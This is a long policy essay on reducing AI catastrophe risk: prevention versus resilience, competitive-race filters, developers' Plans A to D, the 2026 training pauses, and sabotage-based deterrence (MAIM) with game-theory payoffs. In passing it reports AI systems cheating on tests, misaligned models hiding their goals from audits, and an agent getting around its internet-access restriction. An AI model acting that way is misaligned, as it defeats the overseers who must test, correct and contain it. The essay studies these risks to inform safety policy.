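The formula needs adapting for the two scenarios in which people may stay alive but lose control of their future. For domination by one actor, p3 would be the chance that a seizure of power becomes permanent, which divided command or independent courts might reduce. Gradual disempowerment has no clear starting point. It resembles what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call latent and commons risks, in which many people do something harmful because they don't see the damage or because nobody wants to stop alone. Guarding a few laboratories would therefore do little to prevent it.

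Where to add effort also depends on where it already goes. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), accepts that prevention matters most for existential risk. But he finds that developers' safety policies already concentrate on prevention, through model tests and conditions for release, and that developers largely assume it will work. Even prevention that is 99% reliable would probably miss something, and the institutions that would have to react have hardly begun to prepare together. Additional effort may therefore do more good in response, even though prevention deserves the larger total.

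### The case for putting prevention first

Governments also want to avoid milder catastrophes, which are more likely than extinction. A government that aims only to prevent extinction gives no weight to preventing them. With the original numbers, there is a 14% chance of a catastrophe that people contain, a 5.4% chance of a global one that humanity survives, and a 0.6% chance of extinction. Halving p1 halves all three probabilities, but halving p3 leaves the first unchanged and slightly raises the second.

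If a contained catastrophe kills a million people, a global one a billion, and extinction eight billion, the expected number of deaths is about 102 million. Halving either p1 or p2 lowers that to about 51 million, while halving p3 lowers it only to 81 million. So the objection holds against resilience, but on these figures it does not put prevention ahead of response. It would if contained catastrophes were much worse. If each killed 100 million people, for example, halving p1 would leave 58 million expected deaths and halving p2 would leave 68 million.

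Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give extinction extra weight because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. With extinction dominating the calculation, halving p3 is again worth nearly as much as halving p1. A finance minister who has to answer to living voters may not give extinction that much weight.

Preventing smaller disasters also protects response and resilience. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature, concludes that a civilisation that avoids lesser catastrophes would have more resources and better coordination to face an extinction-level threat. For example, a country whose hospitals have just suffered a cyberattack would be less able to cope with a pandemic.

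### Amadori's three filters

The calculation so far assumes that governments can achieve prevention by spending on it. *The Three Filters* (Amadori, 2026) argues that competition makes this almost impossible, and that nearly all plans without global coordination fail. Amadori works for ControlAI, which campaigns for international limits on superintelligence.

His argument starts with the size of the prize. Anyone who built a superintelligence and kept control of it would have an advantage that nobody else could overcome. Each competitor therefore has a reason to cut one more corner, since a single omission probably won't cause a catastrophe but will save time. They stop only when the danger looks too great even to the least careful of them. A state that expects its rival to destroy it might accept a very great danger indeed. Amadori says any plan has to get through three filters under this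 pressure:

1. War between nuclear powers. A superpower that thinks it is losing the race will go beyond spying and sabotage. If the other side's AI project is too well protected to hit directly, it may attack the power grid, back a coup or invade, and nothing reliably stops the fighting from becoming nuclear.
2. Misaligned AI that kills everyone. Companies make their models only as safe as customers require. Programmers put up with an AI that cheats on software tests if they usually catch it. Fixing the failures that customers have already seen gives little assurance about new tasks, including AI research itself.
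3. A "nightmare singleton", or permanent rule by whoever controls the AI. Even if careful developers solve alignment, Amadori expects a government or a ruthless rival to take over their project before they finish.

He concludes that humanity needs enough coordination to slow or stop the race, along with wide public understanding of what superintelligence would mean.

The three filters are a useful check on plans that deal with only one danger. For example, helping a responsible company stay ahead might improve the odds of alignment, but it does nothing to reassure Beijing and leaves one company with enormous power. But the odds of success depend heavily on the argument's requirement that a plan pass every filter. If a plan had a 50% chance of passing each filter once it had passed the earlier ones, it would succeed only 12.5% of the time. With the same 50% chances, the survival-stories argument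 gave humanity good odds because any one success was enough. Planners need to examine whether survival requires every success or just one before they multiply the probabilities.

The first filter is the most open to doubt. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to come in many steps and to advance unevenly across fields, so there would be no single moment when a rival had to attack or lose everything. He also doubts that the United States or China could destroy the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each become resilient enough that the other sees no point in attacking.

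Mazarr's view of the pace of AI progress looks optimistic after the past year's jump in AI performance on freelance jobs. But rapid progress can still come in many steps, and leaders might have time to react to each one. Mazarr accepts that what leaders believe matters as much as what is true. If officials in Washington or Beijing come to believe that AI can bring a sudden, decisive advantage, the war Amadori describes becomes more plausible, whether or not they are right.

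A treaty would also have to withstand the competitive pressure that Amadori thinks defeats everything else, because a country that agreed to stop would have the same reason to cheat that it now has to race. He proposes mutual monitoring and deterrence, backed by a public that understands the danger. That might work, but neither the United States nor China has accepted inspections. Amadori calls plans that ignore competitive pressure "completely useless", yet he gives little guidance on the next best option if countries don't coordinate.

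His filters also leave out misuse catastrophes and escape incidents, where preparation is most likely to work. Many people might survive the least bad outcome he considers, all-out war between nuclear powers, if they had food. He makes a strong case against relying on any plan that lets the race continue, but some measures short of a treaty could still be worthwhile.

### Measures worth having in every scenario

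RAND's "no regret" investments are meant to avoid a choice between forecasts. Chorev and Predd think leaders should prepare whether they are bullish or bearish about AI, because events could force a change of strategy within this presidential term. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compared six very different strategies in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* and identified some first steps that they consider worth taking in any case. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its options open, as they argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

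In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the most detailed case that governments should hire experts, gather information and obtain flexible legal powers now, but hold off on strict regulation until the need is clear. Recruiting scarce specialists and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will be too late. They support almost unlimited spending, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. They also think a treaty banning frontier AI is a bad idea and has no realistic chance in the near future.

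People who doubt AI takeover scenarios support some of the same measures as people who worry about them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, and warns that drastic controls would do harm if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Agreement on a measure is reassuring because the measure is then less likely to depend on one group's forecast.

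Still, "worth having in every scenario" is a demanding standard. It should mean that a measure helps in at least one scenario, does no serious harm in the others, and costs little enough to leave money for better ideas. Some popular proposals fail:

| Measure | Where it helps | Where it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Response staff and contingency plans | Escape incidents, misuse, the early stages of a takeover | A leader bent on domination could abuse the emergency powers |
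| Reserves of food and medicine, and backups for basic services | Misuse, war, a failed takeover | Little, apart from the cost |
| Research on verifying how others use AI chips | Detecting secret projects, and any future treaty | Inspections could expose commercial or military secrets |
| Hidden and dispersed AI data centres | War, because an attack would achieve less | Takeover, because people would struggle to switch the AI off |
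| Tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment | May give the leading country more time | Could provoke a rival or help one country to dominate |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends the planning in the first row, including stronger links between the agencies and companies that would have to work together in an incident. IFP supports verification research and tighter equipment controls in the same set of recommendations, but only the research comes close to meeting the standard.

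Resilience can mean protecting the public from AI or protecting AI systems from attack, and these aims can conflict. Mazarr wants both, and would hide, disperse and harden the data centres that run America's AI systems so that no enemy could destroy them in a first strike. But if one of those systems were misaligned, the same precautions would make it harder to stop and harder for foreign inspectors to see. A planner who favours this measure for its effect on war should at least insist on a shutdown method that an enemy can't use.

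Even the reserves in the second row involve choices. *No Place to Hide*, a study of dangers including pandemics, cyberattacks, nuclear war and volcanic eruptions, found no country that is resilient to all of them. Australia came closest, but it would still need international cooperation and trade. An island can close its ports to keep out a disease, but it can't keep the ports closed for long if it imports its fuel and spare parts.

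Winter and Bullock's proposal has a different weakness, which is that holding off on regulation risks leaving no time to regulate later. If superintelligence might arrive within a year, an agency's need for three years to recruit its staff is a poor reason to wait. Their 5% argument also works only if the other 95% of outcomes are wasteful but not harmful, and if the money has no better use. They do warn against counterproductive measures, but these can be hard to recognise in advance.

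### Whether resilience makes people more reckless

Resilience could create moral hazard in AI development, where people take more risks because someone else will cover the loss. If corner-cutting stops only when the danger looks too great, as Amadori suggests, then anything that makes the danger look smaller will let corner-cutting continue for longer.

The formulas show how much extra recklessness would cancel the benefit. In the original version, halving p3 halves the risk, so p1 would have to double from 20% to 40% to cancel the benefit. With q = 30%, halving p3 reduces the risk so little that an increase in p1 from 20% to 20.7% would be enough. The objection is therefore weak for misuse but strong for takeover. A government that cited its grain stores as a reason to build superintelligence faster would probably make its people less safe.

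Moral hazard also depends on whether the people taking the risk feel protected. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, and developers are unlikely to train a dangerous model because a distant city has stockpiled antibiotics. A private shelter for AI executives is more worrying, since it protects the people who decide whether to go ahead. Politicians might also accept a national resilience programme as a substitute for regulation, particularly if companies lobbied for it as one.

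Resilience can also increase risk more directly. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience will help countries compete. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and thinks a country that adopts AI later but handles the accidents better could overtake the first to adopt it, because what matters is the benefit left after subtracting the damage. This gives companies and governments a selfish reason to invest in resilience, which Mengesha thinks they neglect because its benefits are spread so widely. But a country that suffers less damage from each accident can also tolerate more accidents. It might put AI agents into its power stations sooner than a more cautious country would, and so raise the chance of a failure too large for its preparations.

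This argument is based on incentives, and there is little direct evidence of how AI developers behave when resilience improves. A sensible precaution is to make the conditions for deploying AI independent of how well the public could survive a failure, so that better hospitals, for example, don't entitle a company to run a riskier test.

### Whether to prepare in the open

Preparation could affect the prospects for a treaty by changing how countries negotiate, as well as how they race. A country that could cope without an agreement has less reason to make concessions, but it also has less to fear if the other side cheats, so it can accept inspections that might miss some violations. Which effect is stronger depends on the measure. Defences against engineered disease make cheating less frightening, while a large lead in AI mainly makes a deal seem unnecessary to the leading country.

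Openness can help when each side is unsure what the other would do. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know exactly where the danger threshold lay, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed. He thinks AI developers and governments face a similar problem. He proposes a registry where they would file plans for how they would respond to particular events, and perhaps forfeit a bond if they failed to act. A laboratory game played for small sums is only modest evidence about superpowers, but it suggests that vague warnings about AI will not be enough to bring them together.

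A shared danger may also change the incentives. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game and finds that adding risks such as misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) likewise argues that the United States and China have a common interest in avoiding the race. Neither shows that leaders will act on that interest, but seeing each other openly plan for the same accidents could still help them recognise it.

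Some planners who assume the worst also see coordination as part of planning. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humans can keep meaningful control alongside AI only if competing powers first achieve a reasonably stable security order. That is much less than Amadori's halt to the race, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one country can make itself safe by preparing alone.

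Openness has a limit, because a misaligned AI could also read whatever is published. Publishing the location of every backup system and the exact order of an emergency shutdown would raise q, the number with the largest effect on whether the later layers fail. Mengesha allows for this kind of difficulty, suggesting that the scenarios could be widely available while access to the detailed responses stays restricted. A government could tell its rivals which events would make it act, and invite them to joint exercises, while keeping a paper-only record, away from any AI system, of the details an attacker would need.

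## What an AI developer can do when rivals do not slow down

Amadori treats competition as a force that no developer can resist for long. A developer that is ahead can still slow down or stop until its nearest rival catches up. How long it has depends on its lead, which governments can extend if they want to. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the possible strategies by how much political will there is to make time for safety.

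### Plans A to D

In Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down. In Plan B, the US government tries to buy time without such an agreement. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, with little help from the government. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to get safety measures adopted while the company races. Greenblatt's tentative estimate of the risk of AI takeover is about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

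AI 2040, the July 2026 proposal that Greenblatt co-wrote, keeps the lettered plans and adds two more. Plan C+ slows the companies through American regulation, and Plan S halts frontier development everywhere. Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared most of the plans, assuming someone attempts each from early 2029. The table gives his figures as chances of avoiding a takeover, following Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*. The time shown is the gap between AI that can automate programming and AI that could seize power. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the co-authors assign to each plan happening.

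| Plan | Who acts | Time | Takeover risk | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | The US, China and other states | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | The US government | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | The US government | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: spending the lead | The leading company | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
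| D: race | Nobody slows down | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, and his co-authors disagree widely. For Plan C, Greenblatt puts the takeover risk at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put it at about 70%. By Greenblatt's figures, one willing company could lower the risk by 25 of the 38 percentage points that separate Plan D from Plan A. Greenblatt may now be less hopeful about Plan A, since the individual estimates of its risk in AI 2040 range from 19% to 30%.

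### Why AI 2040 rejects the plans without a deal

AI 2040 calls Plan D "atrocious" because of much the same risks as Amadori's three filters: loss of control, dictatorship and war. It says Plan B could gain more time than Plan C but has a high risk of war, and that a government might carry out the plan's sabotage and skip its slowdown.

They call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". In their scenario, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year in talks, but no deal is reached because the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company pauses grudgingly. As its competitors catch up, the companies tell the president that they can devote a fifth of their computing power to safety and still stay ahead of China. AI resumes building better AI, while the safety teams are too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their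 own work.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained why a few months would not be enough. A capable misaligned model may hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so developers can't count on finding each fault by testing and then fixing it. He also expects companies to change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence, and some of those changes may force a developer to restart a training run. With these delays, he thinks the work would probably take more than a year even with AI helping. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A.

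This is a good argument for preferring Plan A, but a company can't choose Plan A. Its choice is closer to one between Plans C and D, and even pessimists' estimates are a reason for restraint. Kokotajlo gives humanity about a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D and about 30% under Plan C. The estimates rest on slightly different assumptions, but tripling the chance would be worth a great deal of lost revenue.

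Plan C's more serious problem is that it needs a responsible developer in the lead, which gives every developer that considers itself responsible a reason to race. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading companies already reason this way, each seeing himself as a lesser evil than his rivals. It expects the winner to have only a small lead and not to slow down alone. To show that it intends to follow Plan C, a company would therefore have to say beforehand what it will use its lead for, and when.

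### How to spend a six-month lead

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a roadmap that Greenblatt and Larsen drafted for a developer in this position. They assume that a responsible developer is one to twelve months ahead of its nearest rival and that its managers would accept several months of delay to reduce the risk of takeover. Suppose the lead is six months, meaning that the rival will be able to match the developer's current best model in half a year.

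If a developer with a six-month lead stops improving its models, its rival catches up in six months. If the developer continues at half the rival's pace, the rival catches up in twelve. In general, a lead of L months lasts L ÷ (1 − s) months, where s is the developer's speed as a fraction of the rival's. Slowing down gains the developer no more extra time than stopping does, because in those twelve months it makes progress that would have taken six at the rival's pace, leaving six extra months either way. But the developer can choose how capable its models are when it uses those months.

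Greenblatt and Larsen would save most of the lead for later. By default, they would pause once models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work from people, provided they can also be trusted. A month is worth more at that point because the models do much of the work. If AI triples the speed of safety research, a four-month pause yields a year's worth. An illustrative budget might be:

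- One month, spread over the period before the pause, for testing the monitoring and looking for models that hide their goals.
- Four months of pause, in which closely watched models help people to work out whether those models are trustworthy and to correct them if they are not.
- One month in reserve, so that whoever runs the project afterwards does not have to rush the next model.

The roadmap normally ends in a handoff, in which the company lets AI systems it has come to trust build their successors and make the strategic decisions. During the pause, some of the work would go into extending it, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement or by showing governments what the models can do.

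This budget can fail if a rival speeds up. If the rival's own AI triples its rate of progress just as the pause begins, the rival will close the remaining five-month gap in about seven weeks, less than halfway through the pause. Theft can end the lead even sooner. Someone who copies the model weights on the first day of the pause has the same model as soon as they can run it, and can keep improving it during the pause.

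The roadmap describes one exception, which applies if Chinese developers depend mainly on stolen American models and methods. They would then have to slow down whenever the American leader did, so the leader would lose almost nothing by slowing to the pace China could manage alone. But this works only if the other American companies slow down too, since they don't need to steal anything to catch up.

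Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the work done in the pause would be any good. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says that people working with AI on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers, and are unlikely to listen if the honest answer is to back off. He was talking about Plan A, which allows years for the work, and a company with a rival two months behind would find it much harder to accept that it should back off. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend their roadmap only as a good use of limited resources, and say that misaligned AI takeover is arguably its most likely outcome.

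A company could also give up its lead. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes a hypothetical developer, Magma, whose sole objective is to minimise the risk of takeover, so it has no reason to stay ahead for its own sake. It could stop improving its models, let others overtake it, put all its staff and chips into safety research, and give the results to whoever is ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen think this would also show governments that the company meant its warnings, because it would be giving up so much. However, rivals might ignore the research, and Greenblatt and Larsen think few chief executives would allow the plan, though they add that it may seem obviously right in hindsight.

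### Measures a company can take alone

Protecting the model weights comes first, because the other measures achieve little once a less careful developer has a copy. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes how data centres might do this under an international deal. Their outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. A 10-terabyte model would take about 25 years to copy over a connection of 100 kilobits per second. A company could do this without a treaty, but only for models it keeps for research, because serving millions of customers needs a far faster connection. It would also have to protect its training methods, which an employee can memorise and take out of the building.

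A model kept from the public can still do harm. The company's own staff may be using it to write code and plan experiments, which speeds up the race and gives a misaligned model access to the systems that built it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that regulators allow companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company with a six-month lead adopted this rule alone, it would be doing research with models three months behind its rival's. It would lose less by using its newest model only for safety work and older ones to make AI more capable. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it moved safety and alignment work into its more secure computing environments before other research.

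Before a training run, a company should also decide what would make it stop the run, who has the authority to stop it, and what evidence would justify restarting. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that makes pausing the default. When automated monitoring reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says they are expected to pause the activity.

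That rule deals with sudden events. For faults that develop slowly, researchers proposed on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025 that a company audit each model several times during training. If the company finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, it changes its plans and explains why the problem looks unsolvable. If each attempt took three weeks, a six-month lead would allow eight attempts. But each attempt increases the chance that a model passes because it has become better at hiding its faults, which is the kind of failure that worries Kokotajlo most.

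Before using a model, a company can write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular purpose. Writing one shows how many things have to go right. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions that it says must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. As with Amadori's filters, the chances multiply, so eight independent conditions with a 90% chance each would all hold only 43% of the time. Some of Google's conditions can be met in more than one way, which raises the odds. Adding a backup for the weakest condition would strengthen a safety case more than polishing the argument for all eight.

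The people who write a safety case usually want to use the model, so somebody else should check the safety case. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators can examine models the company never releases, which ordinary testers don't see and European law may not cover. They have less power than an inspector with legal authority, because the company chooses whom to admit and what they may publish. The arrangement would be much stronger if the evaluators could report their findings to a government without asking the company first.

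The least familiar measure is to offer AI systems something in return for cooperation. Under Plan A, people prepare to trade with an AI that escapes or makes progress towards escaping, rather than treating it as a complete enemy. An AI that expects to be deleted if anyone discovers its real goals has a strong reason to hide them, but it might disclose them while people can still correct the problem if it expects a modest reward for doing so. Trying this takes little effort, but the AI has to believe the offer, and it may doubt it because companies routinely invent situations to test their models. A company also has to make the offer early, because an AI that thinks it could take what it wants has little reason to accept.

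### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The training pause covered only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also stopped running its most advanced models in research if they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

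When OpenAI made its announcement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that might have critical hacking abilities. The reinforcement learning run resumed on 28 August, and Astra reached its first customers on 3 September. OpenAI said the new security standards had imposed great costs and delays on its research. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing is still needed after a pause ends, and a rival that skips monitoring avoids all of it.

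Anthropic slowed down in the same summer, after its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. So the two leading companies held back at about the same time, each because of its own accidents, and neither could gain much on the other. This shows that companies can stop for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that one of them would stop while the other continued, as Plan C requires. A two-week pause would also use up only about a twelfth of a six-month lead.

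OpenAI had to stop again in September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. This time it paused most other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Cancelling a nearly finished product is a greater sacrifice than a short pause. But by November GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's best model on the Epoch index, so OpenAI had given up one release without losing its competitive position.

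None of these decisions followed from a promise to stop at a fixed point. Anthropic used to have one, an unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed it from its safety policy in February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with the reasoning about lead time, since a company with no lead would fall behind if it paused. But it also means that the company has no commitment to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The summer pauses suggest that a company may stop without a pledge after a sufficiently embarrassing accident, so a pledge would matter more for a danger that had not yet caused one.

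Responsibility for these decisions also changed. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and a spokesperson told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had previously disbanded its AGI readiness and mission alignment teams, CTech reported.

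The new arrangement might work better, because people who sit beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But someone whose own team is about to release a model will find it harder to say that it must wait. OpenAI slowed Astra down after the reported change, which is some evidence that it could still stop. However, it has not said who made that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether that person could overrule a product team that wanted to go ahead.

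## How states can restrain rival AI projects without a treaty

A company that slows down may achieve little if a foreign rival carries on, and only governments have much power over what happens abroad. Without a treaty, a government that hosts a frontier developer has three broad choices. It can race until it is too far ahead for rivals to matter, threaten to wreck their projects, or promise to leave those projects alone and hope rivals do the same. Countries without a frontier developer have to bargain with those that have one, join forces against them, or pick a side.

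### Racing for a decisive lead

Governments that race hope to win so completely that nobody can challenge them afterwards. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the reasoning behind this the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do most AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so a small lead keeps growing. If the United States is three months ahead when its systems begin to speed up research tenfold, then by the time China reaches the same point, American developers will have made progress that would previously have taken thirty months. The winner then uses its lead to build missile defences, drone swarms and cyberweapons, until it could disarm any opponent with little loss to itself.

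Some supporters hope to win without a fight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on AI in exchange for non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. He wants to prevent a last-ditch Chinese attack, but the offer would come just when China had the strongest reason to attack. China would also have to trust a country about to become powerful enough to break any promise.

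*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. One danger is the war in Amadori's first filter. According to AI Frontiers, China's planners would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action, and might try limited strikes or cyberattacks on American data centres and chip factories.

The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If it can't, it will only be the first to lose control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even aligned AI might not be safe in a race, because those who don't put gaining power first tend to lose influence to those who do. Amadori and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether the winning state would remain stable at home.

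### Deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known alternative to a treaty, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The three say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist anyway, not calling for attacks. They contrast MAIM with two more aggressive ideas: seizing a monopoly on superintelligence, and a "pivotal act", in which a single actor uses advanced AI to stop everyone else, for instance by melting the world's AI chips.

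The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who carries it out.

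The threats form a ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage. A bribed engineer might corrupt the training data, so that the model turns out weak and nobody knows why.
3. Overt cyberattacks, for example on the cooling system of a data centre.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or, as Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, includes, on the energy supplies that training needs.
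5. Broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down at each step. It also lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

For the ladder to deter anyone, each state has to see what the other is doing, through spies at first and perhaps through inspections later. Both also need to recognise a red line. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. The computing hardware has to be vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it is, because frontier training needs data centres too big and hot to bury easily, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could cut off the best chips for months or years. Finally, the threats have to be credible, so the attacker must seem able to do enough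 damage and willing to live with the consequences.

MAIM depends on vulnerable hardware, so states that want it to work have to leave their own data centres fairly exposed. Otherwise, a rival might read heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### When the threat works

A simple game shows how much depends on these conditions. A leading state chooses whether to hold back or cross the red line. If it crosses, its rival chooses whether to wait or attack. The payoffs are invented, but they follow the assumption of MAIM's supporters that dominance is very valuable to the winner and disastrous for the loser.

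| What happens | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Leader crosses the line and rival waits | +60 | −80 |
| Rival attacks and stops the project | −30 | −20 |
| Rival attacks but the project survives | +60 | −100 |

The leader loses 30 if an attack works because it has wasted its investment. Attacking costs the rival 20 in any case. If s is the chance that an attack works, then:

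leader's expected payoff from crossing the line under attack = 60 − 90s

rival's expected payoff from attacking = −100 + 80s

The rival gets −80 by waiting, so it attacks if s is above 25%. But the leader holds back only if s is above about 67%.

| Chance that an attack works | Rival's better move | Leader's payoff from crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait (−80 against −92) | +60 | Leader races unopposed |
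| 50% | Attack (−60 against −80) | +15 | Leader races and rival attacks |
| 80% | Attack (−36 against −80) | −12 | Leader holds back |

At 50%, sabotage is worth trying but too unreliable to deter, so the two states come into conflict without restraining each other's projects. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis reports a similar result from tabletop exercises. Players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other in secret, and both continue developing AI at a slower pace. He had yet to see an exercise in which espionage, cyberwar or even physical strikes stopped development, though he admits his sample is limited.

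Even at 80%, small changes can upset deterrence. Suppose the leader suspects that its rival has a secret project that would win if the leader held back. The leader's expected loss from crossing the line is 12, while its expected loss from holding back is 80 times the chance that the secret project exists. If the leader puts that chance above 15%, it does better by crossing the line.

Doubt can also make the rival attack too soon. If the rival isn't sure whether the leader has crossed the line, its expected loss from waiting is 80 times the chance that the leader has. If it attacks, it loses 20 if the leader hasn't crossed the line and 36 if it has. The rival does better by attacking once it thinks there is a 31% chance that the leader has crossed the line, so it would attack even when it believed the leader probably hasn't.

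A risk of war weakens the threat. Suppose an attack carries a 10% chance of a war in which each side loses 500, an average loss of another 50 each. Attacking then gives the rival −86, which is worse than waiting. If the leader knows this, it will cross the line. Higher stakes therefore make the threat less credible, even though they make an attack more frightening to suffer.

Fear of losing control of AI can also give a state reason to hold back. If the leader counts losing control as a loss of 100 and puts the chance of it above 37.5%, crossing the line isn't worth it even without a threat of attack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine the common assumption that a pause runs against a state's own interests. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In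 the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, reassurance and inspections could succeed where threats fail, provided that leaders in both countries believe the danger is that high.

### Whether real states could meet the conditions

Abecassis checks MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. The first three concern the red line. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is. The next two require the threat to be credible in capability and will. The last two require that the punishment outweigh what the state would gain by crossing the line, and that the state act on what it stands to gain or lose. He thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions, especially those about the red line.

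Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also points out that AI lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but companies hand over research to AI bit by bit. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing" in territorial disputes, where no single encroachment seems to justify a war. General progress makes the line even harder to draw. A developer that trains a model to program better for its customers also makes it better at AI research, whether or not it meant to, and can keep improving it after training ends.

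Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested where the limit is. Courts apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks. The cyber example partly supports them, but a foreign government would find it much harder to tell whether AI did 60% or 95% of a company's research last month than to tell whether a city has lost its electricity.

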